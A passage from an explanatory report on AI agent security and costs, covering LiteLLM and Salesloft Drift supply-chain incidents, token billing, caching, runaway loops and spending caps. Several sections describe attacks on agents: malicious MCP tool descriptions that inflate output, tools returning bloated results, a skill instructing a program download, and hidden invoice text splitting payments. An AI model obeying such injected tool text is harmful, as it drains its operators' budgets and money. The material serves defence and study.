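
The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended in March as safe from the TeamPCP malware, and 1.83.0, the clean release that followed. A company that followed the March advice and didn't update its gateway again avoided the malware but still had the database flaw.

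LiteLLM learned of the problem through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, and its notice mentions no victims. This is only weak evidence that nobody lost data, because many customers run the gateway on their own servers, where LiteLLM can't see attacks. The gateway's database can hold a company's keys to model providers, so a successful attack could have been costly.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, affected how LiteLLM's gateway controls access to MCP servers. The gateway could accept a worthless token as a valid one from another system, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. The security company Corgea contrasts this flaw, which let hostile callers through a trusted gateway, with the March attack, which put hostile code inside the gateway itself. Version 1.84.0 fixed the flaw.

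Flaws can also come from code that many tools share. In April 2026, OX Security reported one in Anthropic's toolkit for building MCP software. LiteLLM, which used the toolkit, says an attacker needed a valid key to exploit the flaw in its product.

Careless setup may expose more gateways than any of these flaws. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Expert Insights reports that 294 of them, or 9.6%, accepted the default master key from LiteLLM's documentation, and 191 of those didn't ask for a key at all. An attacker can enter such a server without an AI agent or much skill. Agents make a break-in more serious because one gateway may give access to several model accounts and to internal tools.

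### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records. Drift used OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act inside another without the customer's password, to make this connection.

Salesloft confirmed that attackers got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google found no flaw in Salesforce itself. Each request Salesforce received carried a valid token from an application the customer had approved.

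On August 20, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but it didn't mention that anyone had stolen them. Google gave a fuller warning on August 26, more than a week after the main thefts.

Attackers stole data from hundreds of organizations, and Google analyst Austin Larsen said more than 700 were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The attackers used a Python program to repeat the theft at each organization. In *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, Paganini (2025) reports that they were looking for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Support records often contain such keys because customers paste them into messages when they ask for help.

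On August 9, the attackers also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes that used Drift's email feature, according to Wiz. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft then each revoked the tokens under its own control, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace.

The chatbot played no part in the theft, and tokens from any other application with the same access would have been as useful to the attackers. Business agents carry the same risk because they need this kind of access to do their jobs. The wholesaler could watch every action of its payables agent and still miss a thief who used the agent's key from another computer.

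### Which protections would have helped

Each of these protections works against some of the attacks and does little about the others.

| Protection | Malicious tool | Hijacked package | Flaw in an honest tool | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved registry | Blocks postmark-mcp if reviewers check the publisher | No, because LiteLLM was genuine | No | No, because customers had approved Drift |
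| Fixed versions | Blocks a bad update, but not a tool that was bad from the start | Blocks all three malicious LiteLLM releases | No, and may keep the flaw in place | No |
| Signed releases | Little help | Could expose the March upload, but not October's | No | No |
| Review of changed descriptions | Exposes the Yahoo Finance skill, but not postmark-mcp | No | No | No |
| Short-lived tokens | No, because the tool uses its access while it is valid | Limits later use of stolen keys | Limits later use of stolen keys | Blocks delayed use if the thief can't renew the token |

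An approved registry is a list of tools that employees may install, usually with a copy of each one stored inside the company. It is only as reliable as the review each tool gets. For postmark-mcp, the useful check was to ask Postmark whether it had published the package, since reading the code of the first 15 versions would have revealed nothing wrong. Automated scanning helps when there are many tools to review, but Unit 42's five skills show that some malicious ones still get through.

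Pinning, which means installing one exact version until someone decides to change it, has the best record in these cases. LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because its components were pinned. In October, Socket, another security firm, put LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. At that rate, there would have been roughly 230,000 downloads while the malicious version was on PyPI. Only about 49,000 were of that version, so most users or systems apparently requested a different one.

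A waiting period also helps. Dholakia and Jaff planned one for LiteLLM's own release system, so that LiteLLM would use a new version of a component only after it had been available for a while. Even a one-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM from March and the one from October. But waiting also delays security fixes, which is a problem when attackers can learn about a flaw from the public fix. A sensible rule would delay ordinary updates and let urgent fixes through after a quick review.

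LiteLLM plans to give organizations the fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them, so that those organizations can upgrade before attackers can study the fixes. Until publication, everyone who relies on the public version stays exposed, though fewer attackers know about the flaw.

A signature can show that a release came from its publisher's own system and that nobody changed it afterwards. In March, the attackers skipped LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded packages with no matching release on GitHub, so the packages would have lacked a signature from that process. But few users check signatures, and LiteLLM introduced them only after the attack, for its Docker images. In October, a check wouldn't have helped, because LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

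The company can keep a copy of each tool description it approves and block the tool whenever the description changes, until someone has read the new version. The reviewer needs to see the full text that the model receives, including characters that a normal screen would hide. If someone had read the Yahoo Finance skill this way, the instruction to download an unknown program would have been obvious, because it was in plain English, though VirusTotal's antivirus engines missed it.

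Short-lived tokens would have limited the Drift theft if Salesloft had handled them well. If the attackers had the tokens by the end of June, those tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Paganini reports that the attackers also took refresh tokens, which a service uses to get new access tokens, so an expiry time alone might not have been enough. Okta, which sells identity software, describes a way to tie a token to a private key held by the program that received it. A thief could then use the token elsewhere only by copying the private key too.

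Expiry would also have helped after the October attack on LiteLLM. The attackers waited about four and a half hours to test the cloud keys, so a key that lasted one hour would have expired by then. Expiry doesn't protect a computer where the malware is still running, because the malware can collect the next key too.

Using fewer packages also helps. In May 2026, a different attack put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and doesn't install Mistral's package. The wholesaler could ask the firm behind its purchase-order server which outside packages the server includes and whether it needs them all.

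Removing a bad tool doesn't cancel the credentials it has already taken. Ilyas Makari of the security firm Aikido advised everyone who had installed LiteLLM's October version to replace their credentials, even if they had since updated. That attack was possible because LiteLLM had been slow to cancel one key. To replace credentials quickly, a company needs a current list of the tools its agents use and the credentials each tool holds. Koi warns that MCP servers are often missing from such lists because developers install them without telling anyone.

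## Why is an agent's bill hard to predict?

A company's own agent can run up a large bill during ordinary work, as can someone who steals the company's cloud key. The agent's cost depends on how many steps it takes and how much text it reads, and nobody knows either figure when the task starts.

### How charges build up

The software around a model usually resends the whole context window at every step, so the company pays repeatedly for the same instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results.

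Suppose the window starts with *S* tokens and every step adds *d* more. The first request contains *S* tokens, the second *S* + *d*, and the *n*th *S* + (*n* − 1)*d*. The total input over *n* steps is therefore:

*nS* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows roughly with the square of that number. If *S* is 10,000 and *d* is 2,000, a 50-step task uses 2.95 million input tokens and a 100-step task uses 10.9 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists ordinary input to its Claude Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million tokens, so the tasks would cost $11.80 and $43.60, and doubling the steps multiplies the cost by 3.7. Two separate 50-step tasks would cost $23.60 together, which is a good reason to start a new session for each job.

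Real agents add different amounts of text at different steps. Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF form takes up about 125,000 tokens. If the agent opens one at step 10 of a 50-step task, the software sends it in each of the 40 remaining requests. That adds about 5 million tokens, more than the rest of the task uses. If the agent opens the paper at step 49, the software sends it only once.

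The starting context can also be much larger than 10,000 tokens. Uber uses agents for much of its programming, and *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that connecting more than 100 tools through MCP added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of tool descriptions to each request. Over 50 steps, an extra 60,000 tokens per request adds 3 million tokens, even if the agent never uses those tools. Uber now lets the agent search for a tool and load only the description it needs.

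### What caching saves

With prompt caching, a model provider stores its processing of a text and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens and reading it back costs $0.20, a twentieth of the ordinary price. In the 50-step task, the agent stores 108,000 tokens for $0.54 and reads the other 2.84 million from the cache for $0.57.

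| Input cost with Opus 5.5 | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $11.80 | $43.60 |
| Five-minute cache that never expires | $1.11 | $3.18 |
| One-hour cache that never expires | $1.43 | $3.80 |
| Five-minute cache that expires before every step | $14.75 | $54.50 |

Caching makes the bill much smaller but makes it depend on timing. If an agent waits ten minutes for a person's approval just before step 50, its five-minute cache expires, and that step costs 54 cents instead of 3. Medisetty reports that Uber's engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes. Uber moved those sessions to a one-hour cache and kept the five-minute cache for helper agents that finish quickly.

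The wholesaler's payables agent makes six tool calls per invoice, so it needs about seven requests to the model, including one for its final answer. With the same values of *S* and *d*, and 200 tokens of output per request at $20 per million, an invoice costs about 16 cents with caching. At 2,200 invoices a month, that comes to about $340. Without caching, the same work would cost about $1,050, more than the wholesaler's $1,000 budget. A difficult invoice that took 100 requests would cost $3.58 with caching, as much as 23 ordinary ones.

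Some prices also change partway through a task. Anthropic's cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs five times as much per token once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens. The higher price would apply from step 47 for an agent with the same starting context and growth.

### How much the same task can cost

The most detailed figures on agents' token use come from programming. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check the solution. All the models used the same agent software and tried each task four times. They included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three versions of Claude Sonnet, all of which now have successors.

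The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-answer coding question. Repeated input caused most of the difference. Bai and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely and found that text read from the cache was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though it was the cheapest kind of token. If an agent adds text at a steady rate, its total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, although they describe the growth as exponential.

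When a model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. The paper's abstract instead emphasises that one run of a task can use up to 30 times as many total tokens as another, a figure that TechRepublic's *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict* (2026) repeats as a warning to companies.

Both figures can be right, because twofold is an average and thirtyfold is an extreme. Eight models each ran 500 tasks four times, which gave 4,000 sets of four runs in which an extreme case could appear. Bai and colleagues don't identify the task behind the thirtyfold difference or report how rare such differences were. The twofold figure is the better guide to ordinary variation, but a company that repeats a task thousands of times should expect a wider range than four runs would show.

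These differences matter more for one task than for a monthly total. Suppose the cost of processing each of the wholesaler's invoices had a standard deviation as large as the 16-cent average. If the costs were independent, the standard deviation of the total for 2,200 invoices would be only about $7, or 2% of the bill. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain why a large company would use up a year's budget in a few months. A more likely cause is something that affects many tasks at once, such as more users, longer tasks or a change of model.

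### Whether extra spending brings success

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

The results give a company little reason to assume that a run is going well because it has used a lot of tokens. But an agent may spend more because it has run into difficulty, and some agents recover, so stopping every expensive run early could end some that would have succeeded.

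Agents also used many tokens on tasks they couldn't do, and the customer pays for those tokens even when the agent fails. All eight models failed the same 100 tasks and solved the same 230. Compared with the tasks they all solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500,000 additional tokens per task on the ones they all failed, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues think the models had no reliable way to recognise that they couldn't do a task and stop.

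A provider's price list can't show which model will be cheapest for a job, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, but Kimi K2 used the most and had the lowest success rate.

### Forecasts before and during a task

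People's estimates of a task's difficulty predict its cost poorly. Experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need for each of the 500 tasks. Of the tasks they expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

The models' own forecasts weren't much better. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run tests, then asked it to estimate how many tokens it would need to solve the problem. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, so even those forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate its use, especially of input tokens. Forecasting cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2, and more than twice as much as the task for two older Claude models.

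A forecast can improve once the agent has started work. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical program on records of earlier runs. For each stretch of a run, it tracks the number of requests, how much text they add to the context, and how many tokens they use beyond re-sending the context they started with. If one stretch adds 20,000 tokens and 40 requests follow, those requests will together carry 800,000 extra tokens. The program includes these tokens in its forecast, which it revises as the agent works.

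Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast on 11,712 runs from 240 tasks in coding, search, general knowledge and long documents, using six models. Across all comparisons, its average error was 14.5% smaller than the best rival method's. Its forecasts before the agent started were 2.2% worse than the best rival's on average, but its forecasts of the remaining cost after each completed request were 27.8% better.

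TokenCast could help a company decide when to stop an agent. In a replay of 288 recorded coding runs, stopping rules based on TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. But the replay didn't measure how many problems the agents solved, and an agent can reach the end of a run without solving the problem.

TokenCast also needs records of similar work. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its errors were 31% to 47% larger than those of a model's own forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of the new kind, they were 15% to 18% smaller. At 100 invoices a day, the wholesaler would soon have enough records, but a company that gives its agent a different job every week would find forecasting harder.

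### Uber's 2026 budget

In April 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Uber had encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, as much as possible, and ranked software engineers by how much they used them.

News reports differ on which Uber budget ran out. The Information says it was the AI budget for the full year, while Quartz (2026), citing Business Insider, says it was the budget for Claude Code. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) calls it the IT budget at one point, probably by mistake, since a company's IT budget covers far more than AI.

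Uber's overrun seems to have come mainly from use the company wanted. Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The badly wrong forecast is not evidence that the agents malfunctioned.

Uber then capped spending on each coding tool at $1,500 per employee per month. A spokesperson confirmed the cap, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An employee who used two tools could still spend $3,000 a month.

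By August, according to Medisetty, Uber had one shared allowance for all the tools that engineers use interactively. Engineers receive alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve more. Medisetty presents this as a way to avoid strict caps. Each engineer's terminal also shows a running total of the current session's cost.

Uber also reduced the cost of each task. It assigned cheaper models to helper agents and began condensing long sessions when they reached 400,000 tokens. It let agents write short scripts to query databases, so that only a summary of the results entered the context window. In one test, a query used 1.43 million tokens when the model handled the results directly and 900 tokens when a script did.

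Medisetty, who works for Uber, reports that with the model held constant, the company's cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak, and its cost per session fell by 52% from its peak in June. Weekly requests were 9.4 times as high in August as in February, while total spending had been fairly stable since April. Spending had risen overall since February, however, so the figures don't show that Uber handled nine times the work for the same money. Medisetty gives no dollar totals.

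### Missed budgets at other companies

Overruns like Uber's are common, according to a July 2026 survey by the research firm IDC. IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026) reports that 67% of enterprises exceeded their budget for agents by more than 10% in the previous 12 months. Most of them exceeded it by 10% to 25%, but 18.5% of all enterprises exceeded it by 26% to 50%, and 5.4% by more than 50%.

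Many of these companies couldn't see the spending as it happened. Only 45.4% had real-time dashboards tracking tokens and cost for each workflow, although 61.8% gave their own cost controls one of the higher ratings. Companies that could see their agent costs reported spending an average of $117,558 a month.

IDC concludes that poor visibility causes the overruns, but it doesn't report whether companies with dashboards overspent less often. It also doesn't give the survey's sample size, and IDC sells advice on managing these costs. The survey is good evidence that budgets for agents are often wrong, but it can't show how much of the excess was waste, because a company that finds an agent useful and gives it twice as much work also exceeds its budget.

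Many large companies already manage their cloud bills through FinOps, a practice in which finance and engineering staff share responsibility for spending. Traditional FinOps methods assume fairly stable use and weren't designed for token prices or for work that moves between models, according to the research firm Forrester, as reported by TechRepublic. The Linux Foundation, an industry body, launched a Tokenomics Foundation in 2026 to standardise how companies measure AI costs. Its supporters include Google Cloud, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to IDC's *The Token Is the New Budget Line* (2026). The article also says that only one in five chief executives had created a separate budget line for AI.

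### When a bigger bill is worth paying

A company can judge its spending better if it separates growth in useful work from waste. If the wholesaler doubles its orders and the payables agent processes twice as many invoices, the bill should roughly double. But if the bill doubles while the number of invoices stays the same, someone should check for causes such as an expired cache, an unnecessarily expensive model or a runaway loop.

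Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on a coding project in one weekend because his account automatically bought more tokens whenever it ran out. He blames part of the cost on the agent's mistakes and part on conversations that drifted into work he didn't want (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). He still thinks the benefits of AI outweigh such bills, and says Maxio no longer needs to hire as quickly as its revenue grows.

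Jenkins could be right about Maxio, because tokens are often cheap compared with labour. If the wholesaler's clerk costs $30 an hour and the agent saves two minutes on an invoice, it saves $1 of the clerk's time for 16 cents. The wholesaler could pay three times as much per invoice and still benefit. The saving is real only if the clerk spends those two minutes on something useful rather than on correcting the agent.

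The benefit is harder to measure in software development. In May, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said the company could not yet clearly link its use of AI to more useful features for customers (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Uber now measures the cost of completed work, such as each code change it accepts, and tracks quality, including how often it has to reverse a change. These measures are more useful than ranking engineers by token use, which rewards them for having inefficient agents.

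### Why bills rise as token prices fall

A bill can rise even as tokens get cheaper if token use grows enough. Rogelberg cites the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and 2025 while use grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the use, a bill would be 2.75 times as large.

Economists call this kind of increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal use had soared even though steam engines had become more efficient. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that cheaper tokens lead companies to run more agents, automate more work and generate more code. Lower prices are probably only part of the explanation. Agents have also become more capable, so companies might have used them more even at the old prices.

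Longer tasks can cancel out a cut in token prices, even if the number of tasks doesn't increase. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens for the older Claude Opus 4.1 and $4 for Opus 5.5, which is 73% less. Without caching, the 50-step task would cost $44.25 on the older model, and the 100-step task would cost $43.60 on the newer one.

Providers have also changed how they charge. The Information reports that many companies are struggling with Anthropic's move to charging customers by the tokens they use. When an agent takes 100 steps instead of 50, the customer pays for the extra steps under token billing, whereas the provider bears much of that cost under a fixed subscription.

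## How does spending run away, and what stops it?

Under token billing, an agent that gets stuck keeps adding to the bill until something stops it.

### Loops that start without an attacker

A runaway loop often begins with an error, such as the failed purchase-order lookup described earlier. Retrying is sensible at first, because many such errors clear within seconds. But unless the surrounding software limits the number of attempts, the agent may keep trying for hours.

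Two agents can also run up costs by endlessly replying to each other. Suppose the payables agent emails a supplier to ask for a missing order number, and the supplier's agent replies that it has received the message. The payables agent thanks it, the supplier's agent acknowledges the thanks, and both companies pay for a new run with each exchange. Each run is short, so a limit on steps per run would not stop them.

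A badly worded task can have the same effect. If the wholesaler tells the agent to finish only when the mailbox is empty, it may never finish on a day when invoices keep arriving.

### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) collects reports of such failures from GitHub, where programmers report faults in shared software. Khan chose 21 popular agent projects that either offered a budget setting or had already received a complaint about runaway costs, then searched their fault reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept 110 of the 167 candidates and classes 63 of them as confirmed overruns, in which a user described a reproducible problem. Most of the other 47 are requests for a spending limit or admissions by maintainers that their project lacked one.

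Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 involved poor cost reporting, 13 involved a context that kept growing, and 11 involved work that one agent handed to several others. These counts are rough because a second reader agreed only moderately with Khan about the causes. The two agreed much more closely on which reports were confirmed incidents.

Most of the losses were modest. The largest, one user's loss of about $2,150, dominates the catalogue's total. Another user lost $235 in four days because of a fault in Claude Code.

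Khan's catalogue is good evidence that the same failures recur in separately developed software, but it can't show how often they happen. He chose some projects because they had already had cost problems, and companies that fix a fault privately leave no public report. He found similar reports in 12 of 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related search terms, although only one person classified them. He found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, which is unsurprising because prevented overruns are unlikely to produce complaints.

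### Mandiant's accounting agent

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports a much larger loss, from a Mandiant case study. An accounting agent entered a runaway loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions in progress.

The bill averages roughly $3.30 a call, at more than four calls a second. At $4 per million tokens, a model request would need about 830,000 tokens of input to cost that much. A single agent that waited for each answer could hardly send four such requests a second, so probably either many calls ran at once or some of the money went to paid services other than a model.

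Help Net Security doesn't name the company or explain how the loop began, and the loop cost about 23 times as much as the largest overrun in Khan's catalogue. The case is therefore a useful warning about how fast spending can grow, but a poor guide to typical losses.

### Why the wholesaler's alert comes too late

Suppose the wholesaler starts processing all 100 of the day's invoices at once while the purchase-order server is down. For each invoice, a copy of the agent repeats its lookup every ten seconds, and each attempt adds 2,000 tokens to a context that started at 10,000. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, with caching, total spending would develop like this:

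| Time since the start | Total spending |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | About $800, which triggers the alert |
| 31 minutes | About $1,000, the whole month's budget |
| 60 minutes | About $3,150, if the context window can hold that much text |

The finance manager would have about four minutes to read the email and stop the agent if the email arrived at once, but it may arrive much later. In Amazon's cloud, the activity log records a model call within minutes, but the cost doesn't appear in the billing data until a day later (InfoQ, 2026). An alert based on the number of calls would therefore arrive much sooner than one based on spending. Neither would have helped much in Mandiant's case, where the agent spent over $800 a minute.

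A step limit would work far better here. An ordinary invoice takes seven requests to the model, so the wholesaler could stop any run after 20 requests. Each stuck invoice would then cost about 43 cents, and all 100 would cost about $43.

But the limit applies only to a single run. If the software automatically restarts every failed invoice, the agent could make 18 attempts at each one within the hour and spend about $770. The wholesaler also needs either a limit on restarts or a circuit breaker, which is software that stops all calls to a service after repeated failures.

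### How spending can pass a cap

Even a hard spending cap can act too late. Khan tested five common controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Three of the controls limited the number of steps or turns. The other two, including the budget feature in LiteLLM's gateway, added up the cost after each call. Spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs with each of the five controls.

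Step limits failed because they don't measure money. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, one agent with a step limit spent almost 14 times the cap. The cost trackers failed because they recorded each call's cost only after the model had answered, so they allowed one call too many. An extra call matters a lot with a two-cent cap but very little with a $1,000 cap. Khan used settings that made the 30 runs nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

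Concurrent calls cause a larger overshoot. In another of Khan's tests, three agents shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each needed to make a call that cost 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, so they all passed the check and together spent 69. When Khan made the agents check and reserve money one at a time, only one call went ahead and spending stayed within the budget.

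The same thing could happen at the wholesaler. Suppose it adds a hard cap of $1,000, and the 100 copies of the agent have spent $999.50 between them. All of them check at the same moment and find 50 cents left. Each then makes a request that costs about 9 cents, which takes the total to about $1,008.50.

That overshoot is tolerable, but at $3.30 a call it would be about $330. In general, the overshoot can be as large as the number of calls in progress multiplied by the cost of each. If the spending total also updates late, the overshoot grows by whatever the agents spend during the delay. At the speed of Mandiant's accounting agent, a one-minute delay would cost over $800.

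Khan's solution is to reserve the highest plausible cost of a call before making it. If the remaining budget can't cover that amount, the software refuses the call. Otherwise, it makes the call and returns the unused part to the budget. In the wholesaler's case, no more than five of the 100 requests would go ahead.

He wrote his version in Rust, a programming language that can reject faulty code before it runs, including code that copies a budget or spends the same money twice. A correctly written counter in Python, the language most agent projects use, kept spending within the cap just as well. The Rust version mainly protects a company from its own programmers' mistakes when several agents share a budget.

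Reserving money can also block tasks that the budget would cover, because the software has to guess high. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. In a trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, it allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although almost a cent remained, enough for about five more at the average cost of the completed tasks.

Asking the provider for an exact token count before each call removes most of the excess but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. Neither method works reliably when the provider charges for a model's hidden reasoning, because the usual limit on output length doesn't restrict that reasoning. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's controls on reasoning.

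### Attacks that run up the bill

A denial-of-wallet attack may cost the attacker very little. The agent can still give the right answer and keep its data private, so checks for errors or data theft may miss the attack. The attacker may want to harm a competitor or use up a budget so that legitimate work stops.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, showed how a malicious MCP server could drive up an agent's spending. They kept each tool's name and real function but changed the text around it to require the agent to write out a long list with every call. The server answered the early calls with a progress notice and returned the real result only after the last one. The agent completed the user's task in 76% to 96% of attacked runs, depending on the model and the test.

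The paper's headline figure, a 658-fold increase in cost per query, refers to output tokens, which rose from 87 to 57,255 for one model on one set of tasks. At $20 per million output tokens, that would raise the cost of a query from about a fifth of a cent to about $1.15. The smallest increase was about 66-fold. All the tests used simulated tools and tasks that needed only one tool, so the multiple could be quite different for an agent that already does long jobs.

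The attack used only about six tool calls, so the wholesaler's limit of 20 steps wouldn't stop it. Zhou and colleagues found that token caps and stricter call limits reduced the damage, but that the attack tended to use up whatever the limits allowed. Three monitors that looked for suspicious behaviour flagged less than 3% of the attacks.

A malicious tool can also increase spending by making the agent read more, rather than write more. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested tools that return long, plausible results and encourage the agent to call again. The agent resends those results with every later request, and the victim pays for them each time. In the worst of 243 sessions, total input was 14,293 times the input of the session's first request. That multiple is so high partly because the sessions began with a request of only a few words.

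The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, and the average was 82 cents. The most expensive normal session cost 2.5 cents, although the comparison includes only nine normal sessions. A single $3 loss is trivial, but the wholesaler would lose about $300 a day if a compromised purchase-order server caused one on every invoice.

Shortening old tool results limits this attack. When Zhang and colleagues replaced earlier results with brief summaries, the agents still completed 10 or 11 of 12 tasks that depended on those results. When they deleted the results, the agents completed only two. In tests with long results, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than either summarizing or deleting them.

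The victim can also be the company that sells the agent. Many software firms charge customers a fixed subscription but pay the model provider by the token. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a customer submits a tool that accurately reports whether some background work has finished. The customer then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the background work is complete before it stops. If new updates keep arriving, the work never finishes and the agent keeps checking.

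In one test, a request to create a chat channel took 200 tool calls instead of five. The agent stopped only because it reached the limit Yu and colleagues had set for the test, so the fortyfold increase depends on that limit. The largest increase they report is about 94-fold, from 29 requests to other software to about 2,700. In a separate comparison, token use rose by a median factor of 8.7, which is a better guide to cost.

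Yu and colleagues selected the tasks and simulated the background updates, so these aren't average results for commercial software. The attack is hard to spot, as five security scanners raised no alert on any of 22 such tools. The tests also suggest that an honest customer could cause the same loop by asking for confirmation of something that keeps changing. When the tool checked only the updates that existed at the first check, the agent stopped by itself after 22 calls, compared with 40 when it also had to wait for new updates.

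### Stolen keys

A thief with a company's model key can run up its bill without using its agent. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, the security company Forcepoint warns of such attackers, who run large workloads for their own benefit while the victim pays. They want free computing, unlike denial-of-wallet attackers, who want the victim to lose money or service.

The thief's calls don't pass through the payables agent's software, so a step limit, loop detector or spending counter there can't stop them. The model provider has to enforce the spending cap on the key itself, and the company has to cancel the key once it learns of the theft.

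Long-lived keys and keys that allow too much also make accidents more expensive. InfoQ traces a $14,000 incident to permanent keys kept on a cloud server, and another incident to a single credential that could start any number of cloud machines with no spending limit. It recommends short-lived credentials and rules that stop agents from starting the most expensive machines.

### Agents that can pay, order or refund

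An agent that handles money can cause losses that don't appear on the bill for model use. It could send a supplier $9,400 through a model request that costs two cents. The wholesaler's clerk approves every payment, but if the company let the agent pay invoices under $1,000 without approval, a $1 cap on model use per invoice would not limit those payments.

Retries are especially dangerous with payments. If the bank accepts a payment but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may treat the payment as failed and send it again. The payment software can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique reference and refusing a second payment with the same one. The same method works for orders and refunds.

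The company needs a daily limit as well as a limit on each payment, because hidden text in an invoice could make the agent send ten payments of $900 instead of one of $9,000. The bank or the payment tool should enforce both limits, so that they don't depend on the model following its instructions.

### Choosing limits

The wholesaler could combine several limits. The settings below assume an ordinary cost of 16 cents per invoice, or about $16 a day.

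| Protection | Possible setting | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Email at $800 a month | Gradual growth in use | Too slow for a loop |
| Step limit | 20 requests per invoice | Repeated lookups | Misses a few very expensive calls |
| Cap per task | $1 per invoice | Loops and tools that inflate costs | Misses a large number of cheap tasks |
| Cap per key | $50 a day, enforced by the provider | Total losses, including from a stolen key | Stops every invoice when one fault uses up the money |
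| Loop detection | Stop after three failed lookups | Server failures | Misses calls that succeed or keep changing |
| Payment limit | $1,000 per payment and $5,000 a day without approval | Wrong or repeated payments | Doesn't limit model charges |

The cap per key is the most important because it limits the loss even when the company hasn't foreseen the cause. Khan considers provider-enforced caps stronger, within their scope, than limits in a company's own software, because faulty code can't bypass them. But provider caps can't limit each agent in a session separately or limit total spending across several providers. Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for keys, users and teams.

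A cap per key also gives an attacker a way to stop the company's work. If one malicious tool uses up the day's $50 on a few invoices, the agent can't process the rest. The $1 cap per invoice makes this much harder, because the attacker would have to affect about 50 invoices.

Loops are harder to detect reliably. Software that looks for identical calls would miss Zhou and colleagues' attack, because every call included a new step number. It might also stop an agent that was correctly waiting for a slow job. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for sudden growth in the context. Their medium setting triggered on only two of 1,050 normal runs, and the growth check caught most of the attacks that returned long results. An increase of more than 10,000 tokens in a single step was one of the check's triggers, so a long but harmless PDF could trigger it.

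### The cost of stopping useful work

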